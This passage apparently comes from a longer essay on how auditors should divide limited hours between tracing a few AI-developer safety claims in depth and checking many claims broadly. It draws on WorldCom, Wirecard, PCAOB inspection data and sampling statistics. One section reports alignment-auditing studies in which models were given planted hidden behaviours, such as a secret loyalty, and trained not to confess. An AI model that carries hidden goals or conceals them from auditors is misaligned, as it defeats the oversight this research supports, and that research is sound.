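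In December the auditors had asked one question about a strange number and moved on. In June they kept asking until they reached the person who should have had the documents, and the chain ended there, less than three weeks after they first heard of prepaid capacity. WorldCom also shows that a false chain is hard to keep consistent, though the contradictions help only if somebody compares the records. The company's internal monthly spending reports left out the transfers, but its published figures included them. The chief operating officer noticed the gap in 2001 but accepted an explanation he didn't understand. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, apparently missed mismatched asset balances in its own working papers.

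WorldCom is weaker evidence for depth in other respects. The entries were huge round sums, and an employee in another department who gained full access to the accounts for a different project found them within minutes. A broad check that listed every large round entry in the ledger would probably have found them just as fast. WorldCom's staff had repeatedly refused Andersen's requests for access to that ledger, so access may have mattered more than method. The entries the auditors followed were also less than half of the fraud. Beresford and colleagues found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries, including about $3.3 billion that WorldCom had cut from its line costs in 1999 and 2000 by a different method.

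When the chief financial officer, who had directed the fraud, learned of the 2001 audit, he wrote to the controller that he did not want a comprehensive one but something "very in-depth in certain areas & spending". An in-depth audit can miss false entries if the person responsible for them steers it elsewhere, which is one reason for auditors to pick the claim themselves, perhaps at random.

### Wirecard: a chain that stopped before the bank

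Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from card payments that partner firms processed for customers it had referred to them. According to its books, the partners paid most of what they owed into trust accounts. After the Financial Times questioned whether these revenues were real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains that such an investigation requires a higher standard of evidence than an ordinary audit and can involve tracing chains of transactions to their origin.

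KPMG found that the amounts in Wirecard's books matched the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY, the company's regular auditor. But the trustee's letters gave only quarterly totals, and KPMG wanted statements from the bank itself. It never received any for 2016 to 2018, which left about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts unverified. It could verify only €85 million, which the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. Nearly all the documents that KPMG received were electronic copies whose authenticity it could not check. After six months, KPMG could not say whether the revenues existed.

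In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard presented this result to investors on 28 April as good news, saying the audit had identified no incriminating evidence for the allegations of false accounts. That was a poor summary, because the investigation could not reach the evidence. An auditor who has to stop partway down a chain of sources should state prominently which links they failed to reach, because the company has a strong incentive to describe an unfinished check as a clean one.

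Two months later, on 18 June, EY refused to sign off the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet, according to *The rise and fall of Wirecard*. On 22 June Wirecard said that the money had probably never existed, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

Wirecard would have passed a light check that compared its books with the trustee's letters. The problem emerged because auditors insisted on confirmation from the banks, the last link in the chain. But confirming a balance with a bank takes one step, and an auditor could do it for every account a company holds without studying the records in between. So Wirecard is a better argument for checking the link that the company does not control than for checking every link. AI auditors will have fewer chances to check evidence that the company does not control.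 A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer used, but usually nobody outside the company has a separate copy of a test transcript or a release decision.

Wirecard also shows that a determined company can supply a chain of evidence that looks consistent. In March 2020 an employee at a bank branch told KPMG that the money was held there for Wirecard, and scanned confirmations from two banks supported this. KPMG insisted on direct confirmation from the banks' central departments, which the pandemic delayed. KPMG also compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%, though it had not finished checking whether the data were genuine. After the collapse, EY described a fraud "involving multiple parties around the world in different institutions", according to MLex's *Wirecard audit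 involved 'deliberate' deception to bolster company value, EY says* (2020).

Some of the false documents came in response to the investigation. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that the former head of accounting forged papers in early 2020 about a €50 million payment, after KPMG had asked for proof of its authorisation. He denied any part in the wider fraud. If an auditor requests documents one at a time, a forger can learn from each request what to make next. It's safer to copy the records directly from the company's systems, or at least to ask for all of them at once. The criminal case is still open, and Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the verdict date for the former chief executive and two co-defendants.

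### What one sound chain says about the other claims

An auditor could trace the hacking claim through all six links in both directions, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the company encrypts its weights. This is the most serious objection to tracing a single claim in depth, and the sampling arithmetic supports it.

Defenders of depth can reply that many claims come out of the same processes, so following one claim also tests the processes behind others. Suppose 25 of the developer's 60 claims are scores from one test harness, and 40 concern models that passed through the same release gate, the review that decides whether a model may be released. Following the hacking claim to its sources examines both the harness and the gate. If the grader marks a correct answer as a failure whenever it contains an extra line break, all 25 scores are suspect. An auditor who only compared published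 scores with internal ones would miss this error, because all 25 would match.

The PCAOB's standard for financial controls gives this reply some support. Under the standard, one control may address the risk of error in several parts of the accounts, and automated controls generally count as less risky than those that depend on an individual if the general controls over the company's computer systems work.

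The reply fails if the process isn't shared. Two teams may both say they use the company's harness when one has modified its copy. Before generalising, the auditor should check the harness's log to see which claims went through it.

It is also much weaker for processes that people carry out. If a release committee skips its review for one model in ten, an auditor who follows one randomly chosen model has a 90% chance of seeing the committee do its job. The auditor would learn that the review can work, but not how often it does. Some parts of a claim may also be unique to it. An auditor can't judge from the threshold for hacking whether the company chose a sensible threshold for biological weapons, even if the same harness ran both tests.

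The reply is weakest when senior people bypass the process. At WorldCom, they ordered the false entries after the quarter had ended. An auditor who traced an ordinary bill for line costs from the invoice to the ledger could have found every step in order, because the fraud never passed through those steps. Similarly, an auditor could find that an AI developer's release gate is excellent and still learn nothing about a model that an executive released without it.

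Auditors can generalise more from a fault than from a clean result. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. One fault in the harness is enough to put all 25 scores in doubt. Tracing the hacking score to its sources and finding no fault supports that score, but it supports the other 24 only to the extent that they depend on the same software.

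## The case for screening widely and then tracing a few claims

Many auditors combine breadth and depth in the same audit. They look briefly at everything, work out where a serious error is most likely or would matter most, and spend most of their hours there. Security assessors do something similar at NIST's middle level of coverage, where they add important items to a representative sample.

Some writers on AI auditing take this approach. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who set their priorities from the company's risks instead of reviewing each department in turn. Brundage and colleagues divide the work by how fast things change. Auditors would periodically do in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture. They would review big changes, such as a new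 release, as they happen, and use automated tools to continuously monitor whatever changes fastest.

### Audit risk and materiality

Financial auditors use the audit risk model to decide how hard to look. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines its components, which auditors often multiply together:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

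Inherent risk is the chance that a statement is seriously wrong before the company applies its own checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The auditor can change only detection risk, so a statement with higher inherent or control risk needs more audit work.

A longer version of the formula in the PCAOB's sampling standard supports working in stages. It splits detection risk into the chance that broad comparisons miss an error and the chance that detailed tests then miss it too. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and inherent risk is at its maximum. With no controls or comparisons to rely on, the detailed tests can miss no more than 5% of serious errors. If the company's controls catch half of the errors and the comparisons catch 70% of the rest, the detailed tests can miss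 up to 33% of those that remain. Broad checks that take little work therefore reduce the amount of laborious testing needed.

The same arithmetic applies to safety claims. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% on each claim and judges two of them as follows.

| Claim | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Links to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below the hacking threshold | 80% | 60% | 10% | Six |
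| New staff complete security training | 20% | 30% | 83% | One |

For the hacking claim, the allowed detection risk is 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.6), or about 10%. If a false claim has one bad link out of six, and the auditor always recognises a bad link on opening it, opening five links misses the fault 17% of the time, so the auditor has to open all six. For the training claim, the allowed risk is 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.3), or 83%, and opening one link at random is just enough.

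These percentages are guesses, and the PCAOB says that its formula isn't meant to include every factor. The formula also assumes that auditors almost never overlook an error in front of them, which is optimistic for test transcripts.

A claim is "seriously wrong" if it contains a material error, meaning one that could change the decision of someone relying on it. For the hacking claim, grading errors become material at 19, because correcting that many would raise the score to the threshold of 50. An auditor who regrades nine of the 69 failed tasks, chosen at random, and agrees with every verdict can be 95% confident that there are fewer than 19 errors. If the published score had been 47, three errors would be enough to reach the threshold, and the auditor would have to regrade 33 of the 53 failures for the same confidence. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,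 outside assessors who rerun a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The difference in sample sizes is a good reason for this practice.

### A staged audit of 60 claims

With the same 240 hours as before, an auditor could proceed like this:

1. List the 60 claims and screen each one, at an hour per claim. Does the score match the internal table? Are the dates in a sensible order? Does a record exist for every link?
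2. Trace four claims through all six links, which takes 96 hours. These are the claims where an error would do the most harm, and any that looked odd in the screening, such as a release approved before its test.
3. Trace two more claims, chosen at random from the other 56, which takes 48 hours.
4. Keep the last 36 hours for following up whatever goes wrong.

The random traces mainly test the screening. If one exposes a fault in a claim that had looked fine, the auditor should trust the other clean results less. But two traces are a weak test. If 11 of those 56 claims were false, the auditor would have only a 36% chance of picking a false one.

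How far the auditor should widen the audit after a failure depends on what failed. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds more errors than expected should revise the risk assessment and reconsider other tests that relied on it. The auditor ordinarily has to reconsider more after finding fraud than after finding a mistake. At our developer, an auditor who found a grading bug would check the other 24 scores from the same test harness. A backdated sign-off would cast doubt on every claim the same manager approved. In either case 36 hours might not be enough, so the auditor needs the right to extend the audit or report that it is incomplete.

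### Stopping early or going on

Auditors can also work in stages within one large set of records. In sequential or "stop-or-go" sampling, the auditor examines a first batch, stops if it is clean, and otherwise examines more.

Suppose a second person must approve every change to the developer's safeguards, and the log lists several thousand changes. The auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% went through without approval. As the discovery sampling formula showed, checking 59 changes is enough if all were approved. If one was not, the auditor might extend the sample to 93 and accept the control if no others fail, because one failure in a fixed sample of 93 gives the same confidence. But this gives a bad control two chances to pass. If the true failure rate were 5%, the auditor would accept the control 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

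A slightly larger first batch solves this. The auditor checks 69 changes and stops if all are sound. If exactly one fails, the auditor checks 32 more and accepts the control only if all of those are sound. The auditor rejects the control if two changes fail at any point. This keeps the risk just under 5%, and if the true failure rate is 0.5%, the auditor checks about 77 changes on average instead of 93. The auditor has to set these rules in advance, since anyone who keeps checking more changes until the result looks good will pass too many bad controls.

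### How the PCAOB picks audits to inspect

The PCAOB uses a mixed method to inspect audit firms, choosing most audits by risk and some at random. Under its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. In 2025 its inspectors reviewed 64 audits by each of the "Big Four" firms. They picked 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying current topics, such as work sent to offshore service centres, reviewed the other four. Inspectors read only parts of each audit, usually the riskier parts.

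The main measure is the share of audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Adding up the figures in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and the matching reports on Ernst & Young LLP, PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP and Deloitte & Touche LLP gives these totals:

| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those chosen by risk | Deficient audits among the rest |
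|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The risk-based picks failed more often in both years, so the inspectors' ranking probably has some value. But the gap in 2023 could easily be chance, and a fifth of the audits that inspectors had not picked for risk were also deficient. An inspector who looked only at the riskiest audits could not have known that. In 2015 James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, asked whether some random selection could help show how widespread deficiencies are (Whitehouse, 2015). The random part of the selection is still small, and the PCAOB warns that its selection as a whole is not representative.

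The combined Big Four rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the last drop had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random variation. The post offers a more lenient regulator as a plausible but speculative explanation, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Ernst & Young credits investment in technology, among other changes, for its drop from 28% to 5%, according to CFO Dive. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives rates of 34% and 33% for BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms in the same round of reports. Outsiders can't tell how much of the Big Four's fall reflects better audits and how much more lenient inspection. Published failure rates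 for AI developers would be hard to interpret for the same reason if the auditor's strictness changed from year to year.

### Whether software removes the choice

If software can check every record, an auditor may not need to sample. Financial auditors increasingly test whole populations this way, for example by matching every sale to a shipment and a payment. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover what it calls technology-assisted analysis. An auditor who uses software to flag unusual items must investigate whether they point to errors or weak controls.

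Testing everything removes the risk of an unlucky sample but not the risk of missing an error. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, writes that an auditor can test 100% of the wrong criteria and end up with "a clean-looking file that answers the wrong question". KPMG had this problem at Wirecard, where the transaction records matched almost perfectly but might not have been genuine.

At an AI developer, software could compare scores and check that every transcript names the released model, and a language model could read the transcripts. If 25 of the claims rest on 100 transcripts each, there are 2,500 transcripts to screen. If the software wrongly flags 2% of them and a person needs half an hour to clear each one, the false alarms alone would take 25 hours, about as long as one full trace. Automation greatly reduces the work of screening, but people still have to decide which alarms to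 pursue. It helps far less with records that nobody keeps in a searchable form, such as what a release committee discussed.

### AI agents that audit models

To test whether AI agents can also do some of the deeper investigation, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask an agent to find it. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its investigator agent found the root cause of one model's misbehaviour in 10–13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment*. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

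In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 versions of an open-weight model and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, with the average across tools ranging from 22% for the hardest type of training to 51% for the easiest.

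One of these set-ups comes close to a test of screening followed by tracing. Sheshadri and colleagues first ran Petri, an automated tool that probes a model with many different scenarios, and kept the 50 most worrying conversations. The agent could read summaries of these, open any of them in full, and question the model directly. It did slightly worse than with chat alone, at 30.9%. It detected models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. The scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so a better screen might have helped. Still, a human auditor could make the same mistake and assume that only the flagged claims might be wrong.

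Pooling helps most when the investigations differ. On one type of model, the agent found a planted hostility to AI regulation in one run out of 16 with chat alone, but in 15 with each of two of the other tools. Repeating the chat investigation would have been a slow way to find it.

Stronger agents would probably beat these figures, but in every experiment here the agents audited a model, not a company. An agent that discovers a model's secret loyalty has not learned who approved its release or whether the company hid a bad test result. The agents also knew there was something to find. A company's auditor doesn't know that, and would have to trace up to ten guesses per investigation, nine or all ten of which could be wrong.

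### Objections to ranking claims by risk

A risk ranking depends on how well the auditor knows the company. Suppose the hacking claim deserved its higher ratings, but the auditor had given it the same low ratings as the training claim and opened one link. The chance that the claim is false and the auditor misses it would be 40%, not 5%. Such mistakes are especially likely when someone is hiding something. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that auditors who focus their risk assessment on errors may overlook the risk of fraud. Screening every claim and tracing a few at random gives the auditor some chance to correct a bad ranking, though not a large one with only two random traces.

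The company can also guess which claims will rank highest. Inspectors looked at revenue in 185 of the 256 Big Four audits they reviewed in 2025, so a firm could expect them to check it. An AI developer would expect questions about hacking and biological weapons, and could keep careful records for those claims while neglecting the rest. The PCAOB makes its random selections partly to be unpredictable, and random selection may also deter cheating. But in the plan above, each claim outside the top four has only a one-in-28 chance of a full trace.

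Finally, an auditor who splits the budget may neither screen nor trace well. Suppose exactly one of the 60 claims is false, and an hour of screening has a one in ten chance of exposing it. If the ranking is no better than chance, an auditor following the staged plan has a 19% chance of finding the false claim, barely better than the 17% for ten random traces. If the ranking has an even chance of putting the false claim among the top four, the auditor's chance of finding it rises to 57%. But a depth-first auditor could also rank the claims, and would have time to trace the top ten. The 60 hours of screening are therefore worthwhile mainly if they change which claims the auditor traces. Auditors could test this by writing down their ranking before the screening and comparing it with the one they use afterwards.

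## How the spread of errors decides between depth and breadth

An auditor who expects most faults to show only when someone compares several records will want to trace claims in full. If the auditor instead expects a few thoroughly bad claims among many good ones, they will want to check as many claims as possible. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much these expectations matter.

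Suppose a developer has 40 claims with six links each, 240 links in all, and the auditor can check only 60 of them. A depth-first auditor picks ten claims at random and checks all six links of each. A breadth-first auditor picks 60 links at random from across all the claims. Assume for now that every check takes the same effort, that the faults are honest mistakes scattered at random (deliberate placement is a separate problem), and that the auditor recognises any fault visible in the records they open.

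### Faults that show on their own

In the simplest case, four of the 40 claims have one bad link each, and anyone who checks that link will see the fault. For example, the published score might not match the internal table, or the transcripts might show that a tool crashed in half the tasks.

The depth-first auditor misses all four claims with probability 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or 30%, leaving a 70% chance of finding at least one. The breadth-first auditor misses all four bad links with probability 180/240 × 179/239 × 178/238 × 177/237, or 31%, leaving a 69% chance. Either way, each bad link has a one-in-four chance of being among the 60 checked, so the auditor finds one of the four on average.

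If most faults are like this, the two methods find them equally well, and the auditor can choose on other grounds, such as cost.

### Faults that show only in comparison

Now suppose the same four claims each have a fault that the auditor can find only by comparing two particular links, such as transcripts and a release record that refer to different versions of the model.

Tracing still has a 70% chance of finding at least one fault, because a full trace always includes both links. The breadth-first auditor now needs to sample both links of the same pair. The chance of that is 60/240 × 59/239, or about 6%, for any one pair, and about 23% for at least one of the four pairs. If it takes a comparison of three links to reveal a fault, the breadth-first auditor's chance of finding at least one falls to about 6%, while tracing stays at 70%.

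Software testers have some data on how common similar faults are in programs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to occur together before a program failed. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to tell, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises this and related work as a rule that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve more.

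The percentages are for programs and don't apply directly to evidence chains. But if faults in evidence chains follow a similar pattern, comparing pairs of links would catch most of them, and an auditor who knew which pair to compare wouldn't need full traces. With 60 checks, the auditor could compare the same two links in 30 of the 40 claims, such as the model version in the transcripts and the one in the release record. The auditor would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of the four faults if all four are mismatches between those two links, and no chance if they are all elsewhere. This plan is therefore more likely to find a fault than ten full traces only if the auditor is more than about 70% sure of having picked the right pair.

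### One claim that is bad throughout

Errors can also be concentrated in one claim. Suppose 39 claims are sound and one is bad in all six links, because one team rushed the whole test. Ten traces include that claim only 25% of the time. An auditor who checks one link in every claim is certain to find it, and has 20 of the 60 checks left over. Sixty links drawn at random find it 83% of the time, because they miss some claims altogether.

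Once the auditor has found one bad link in this claim, checking the other five adds little. It may show how bad the claim is, but the auditor already knows that the claim needs a full trace. Checking more than one link in any of the sound claims also did not help find this error.

Two plans between the extremes show how the odds shift. In the first, the auditor checks three random links in each of 20 claims. In the second, the auditor checks one link in every claim and a second link in half of them.

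| Plan for 60 checks | Four faults that show alone | Four mismatches between two links | One claim bad throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six links in 10 claims | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Three links in 20 claims | 69% | 35% | 50% |
| 60 links at random | 69% | 23% | 83% |
| One link in every claim, two in half of them | 68% | 13% | 100% |

No plan is best in every column. Suppose an auditor has to choose between ten traces and 60 random links, and thinks the errors are either mismatches or one thoroughly bad claim. That auditor should trace unless the bad claim seems at least 45% likely. Few auditors could defend a probability that precise, which is a fair reason to split the budget.

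Any of these methods can easily find a fault that many claims share. If a faulty grader spoils one link in each of ten claims, the ten traces have a 96% chance of exposing it and the 60 random links have a 95% chance. The layout matters for rare faults, which are harder to find.

### How much 60 checks are worth

Statisticians have long studied the clustering of errors, mostly because of household surveys. Travelling to another village costs much more than interviewing another household in the same one, so survey teams use cluster sampling, in which they pick some villages at random and interview several households in each. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, schooling and diseases, so a researcher learns less about the country from ten households in one village than from ten households in ten villages. In an audit, each claim corresponds to a village and its links correspond to the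 households.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are. If a share *p* of all links is bad, and the auditor has found one bad link, the chance that another link in the same claim is bad is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With 5% of links bad and ρ = 0.3, that chance is about one in three. With ρ = 0, it stays at 5%, so finding one bad link doesn't change the odds for the others in the claim. With ρ = 1, a claim with one bad link has only bad links.

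The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For *m* links checked per claim, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With six links per claim and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 60 checks in ten full traces therefore give as much information about the overall rate of bad links as 60 / 2.5 = 24 independent checks. If all 60 were clean, the auditor could use discovery sampling to rule out a rate of bad links above roughly 12%, compared with 5% for 60 independent checks.

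Two of the three examples fit this scale. The thoroughly bad claim has a ρ of 1. The four isolated faults have a ρ slightly below zero, because a claim with one bad link never has another, and this is why tracing came out a percentage point ahead. The mismatches don't fit, because the design effect only describes how errors cluster when they are visible in single links. Each link in a mismatch looks sound by itself, so an auditor who scored the links separately would record no errors and could not calculate ρ.

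A ρ of 0.3 is high for a household survey. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found an average of 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 surveys. It looks more ordinary for AI tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Allowing for these groups made the standard error (the usual measure of an average's uncertainty) 3.05 times as large for DROP (a reading test), 1.88 times as large for MGSM (the same mathematics problems in ten languages) and 1.10 times as large for RACE-H (another reading test). Working backwards from these ratios and the average group sizes gives a ρ of very roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

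Repeated judgments by language models are even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that had rated the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, it put ρ between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. An auditor who uses a model to screen transcripts would gain little by having it read each one ten times, and would do better to have it read more transcripts.

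Some auditors already allow for clustering with a rule of thumb. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* adds 20% to the sample for two-stage sampling, because the payments do not all have the same chance of selection. If clustering were the only problem and the auditor checked six items per group, a 20% increase would be enough for a ρ of 0.04. With a ρ of 0.3, the sample would have to be two and a half times its original size.

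### How many links to open in each claim

Judged by the design effect alone, checking one link per claim is best whenever ρ is positive. But before reading a claim's first record, the auditor may have to get permission, learn how a team's software works, and find the person who ran the test. Let *c*₁ be the time this preparation takes for each claim, and *c*₂ the time it takes to check each link. If the auditor opens *n* claims and checks *m* links in each, the total time is *n*(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*).

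The variance of the estimated error rate is proportional to the design effect divided by the number of checks, or [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / (*nm*). To get the most precise estimate for a given budget, the auditor should make the product of cost and variance as small as possible. The *n* cancels, and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on *m*:

*c*₁(1 − ρ)/*m* + *c*₂ρ*m*

The first term falls as *m* grows, because the auditor spreads the cost of opening a claim over more links. The second rises, because extra links in the same claim repeat what the auditor already knows. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

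*m*\* = √[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If opening a claim takes 20 hours and checking each link takes two, then with ρ = 0.3 the best number of links to check per claim is √(10 × 0.7/0.3) = 4.8, or about five of the six. If opening a claim takes only as long as checking a link, the best number is √(0.7/0.3), or about 1.5. If ρ is zero or negative, Aliaga and Ren advise taking every unit in each chosen group.

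The next table shows what an auditor could do with 240 hours at a developer with several hundred claims, if each link takes two hours and ρ is 0.3. "Worth" means the equivalent number of independent checks.

| Links per claim | Opening a claim takes 20 hours | Opening a claim takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 claims, worth 10 checks | 60 claims, worth 60 checks |
| 2 | 10 claims, worth 15 checks | 40 claims, worth 62 checks |
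| 5 | 8 claims, worth 18 checks | 20 claims, worth 45 checks |
| 6 | 7 claims, worth 17 checks | 17 claims, worth 41 checks |

When access is hard to get, the auditor can reach only seven to ten claims under any plan, so they may as well read most of the links in each one. But reading six links per claim loses about a third of the information the auditor could have had if access is easy to get. The auditor therefore has more reason to choose breadth if the company sets up access to all its systems once, at the start of the audit, and depth if it requires a new request for every claim.

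The auditor doesn't need to know ρ exactly, because the optimum is fairly flat. With 20 hours to open a claim, any number of links from three to six gives a variance within about 5% of the best. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* shows the same pattern in clinical research. In its example, a subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. A study with one measurement per subject costs 12,180 units in total, compared with 8,640 for three, 8,400 for four and 9,660 for eight, so most of the saving comes from the first two extra measurements.

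Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, calls the cost model oversimplified but probably adequate for general guidance. A survey usually measures many things, each with its own ρ, so the designer has to compromise. An AI auditor would face the same problem because errors in security records may cluster quite differently from errors in test scores. Yansaneh also notes that the best sample size per group doesn't depend on the total budget. An auditor with twice the money should therefore open twice as many claims and trace each one to the same depth.

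### Estimating errors is not the same as finding them

The formula gives the most precise estimate of how common bad links are, but it can be a poor choice for an auditor who wants to catch at least one serious error.

Suppose again that there are 40 claims, and that four contain a mismatch that shows only when the auditor compares two links. The auditor has 240 hours, and needs 20 hours to open a claim and two to check each link. Under the formula, the auditor opens eight claims and checks five links in each, which gives a 44% chance of exposing at least one mismatch. Tracing all six links in seven claims raises the chance to 55% and leaves 16 hours to spare. The sixth link adds almost nothing to an estimate of the error rate, but in a third of the mismatched claims it is one of the two links the auditor needs to compare.

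Depth is still better for finding errors when access takes many hours. Suppose each of the four faults is visible on its own. Tracing seven claims in full has a 55% chance of exposing at least one fault, while checking one random link in each of ten claims has a 16% chance. The breadth-first auditor spends 200 of the 240 hours gaining access.

Checking more items in fewer groups can also be cheaper for pass-or-fail decisions when errors barely cluster. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* calculates the samples needed to accept or reject a whole batch with limited risks of error in both directions. With a ρ of 0.01 and costs that work out to $500 per group and $10 per item, checking 13 items in each of two groups costs $1,260, while checking one item in each of 20 groups costs $10,200. But that ρ is tiny. If errors clustered strongly, an inspector who visited only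 two groups would learn very little.

### The breadth–depth dilemma

In one result from research on decision-making, the size of the budget seems to determine whether depth or breadth is better. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz et al., 2020) models someone with a fixed number of samples to divide among many options of unknown quality. Each sample is a success or a failure, and better options succeed more often. The person must allocate all the samples before seeing any results, and then picks the option that looks best.

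A person with only a few samples should use each one on a different option. This holds up to about five samples if every level of quality is equally likely, about three if most options are good, and about ten if most are bad. With more samples, the best number of options to test grows only as the square root of the number of samples, so someone with 100 samples should test ten options ten times each and ignore the other 90 they could have tried.

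The square-root rule seems to favor full traces, but it models a person who wants one good option and can ignore the rest, which an auditor can't do. Applied literally to 60 checks, the rule gives about eight claims with seven or eight checks each. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of a student looking for the most promising field of research, who loses little by never hearing of the second-best field. An auditor's job is not to identify the soundest of 40 claims. The public also wants to know about the claims the auditor ignored, and one of them might be the dangerous one. This is also why having more money doesn't justify deeper checks under the survey formula, which is meant for describing the whole population.

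Samples in the model also differ from links in an evidence chain. Sampling the same option again in the model gives another noisy measurement of the same quantity, which helps by averaging out random error. An auditor who moves to the second link in a chain is checking a different fact.

The model fits auditing better if the auditor is looking for the worst claim, the one with the largest share of bad links. Finding a bad link then counts as a "success", and successes are rare at a mostly careful company. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that the turning point rises steeply and without limit as successes become rarer. An auditor looking for one very bad claim among many good ones should therefore keep spreading the checks even with a fairly large budget, which agrees with the example of the claim that was bad throughout.

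In another version of the model, the person sees some results before allocating the next samples. The best plan is to sample many options first and then return to those that did well, and it covers more options than the best plan without feedback. This resembles screening claims and then tracing a few. But the exact thresholds depend on the model. For example, in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), where evidence builds up continuously over time, the best policy with a small capacity is to sample exactly five options, no matter how common good ones are.

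Research on data labelling gives another reason not to borrow a sampling rule from a task with a different aim. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined how to compare two AI models reproducibly with a fixed number of human ratings, and found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than rating more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) aimed for broad coverage of a panel's labels across many items, and found that in all 15 settings tested, spreading the budget saved more than concentrating it.

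### Quantities that nobody seems to have measured

To use this arithmetic at an AI developer, an auditor would need figures that do not appear to exist. The two most important are ρ, which measures how strongly bad links cluster within claims, and the share of faults that show only when someone compares links. If opening a claim takes 20 hours, the best number of links to check per claim is five when ρ is 0.3, all six when it is 0.1, and about three when it is 0.6. The share of faults that need a comparison matters more, because random checks find isolated faults 69% of the time and mismatches only 23%.

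The published studies of developers' claims score each claim as a whole, based on the public evidence that accompanies it. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 creators of AI models and judged only 21% directly verifiable from the published material. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims in model cards (the summary documents that accompany models) and evaluation reports, and found 38.1% well supported overall but only 26.3% of the safety claims. A claim with poor public evidence may still be true, and one score per claim can't show whether errors cluster among its links.

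The basic error rate per link is also unknown, as are the hours it takes to open a claim and the chance that an auditor will recognise a fault in the records. Auditors could easily record the hours on timesheets, but the clustering of errors is harder to measure. Survey designers estimate ρ from earlier surveys. Auditors who open only one link per claim cannot estimate it, because they never see two links of the same claim. The first auditors of AI developers therefore have a reason to trace some claims in full, even where breadth would find more errors.

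For each trace, auditors would need to record which links were bad and whether someone looking at that link alone would have noticed. If 5% of links are bad, ten full traces contain only about three bad links, so auditors would have to pool records from many audits before the estimates were of much use.

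## What changes if the developer may be concealing something

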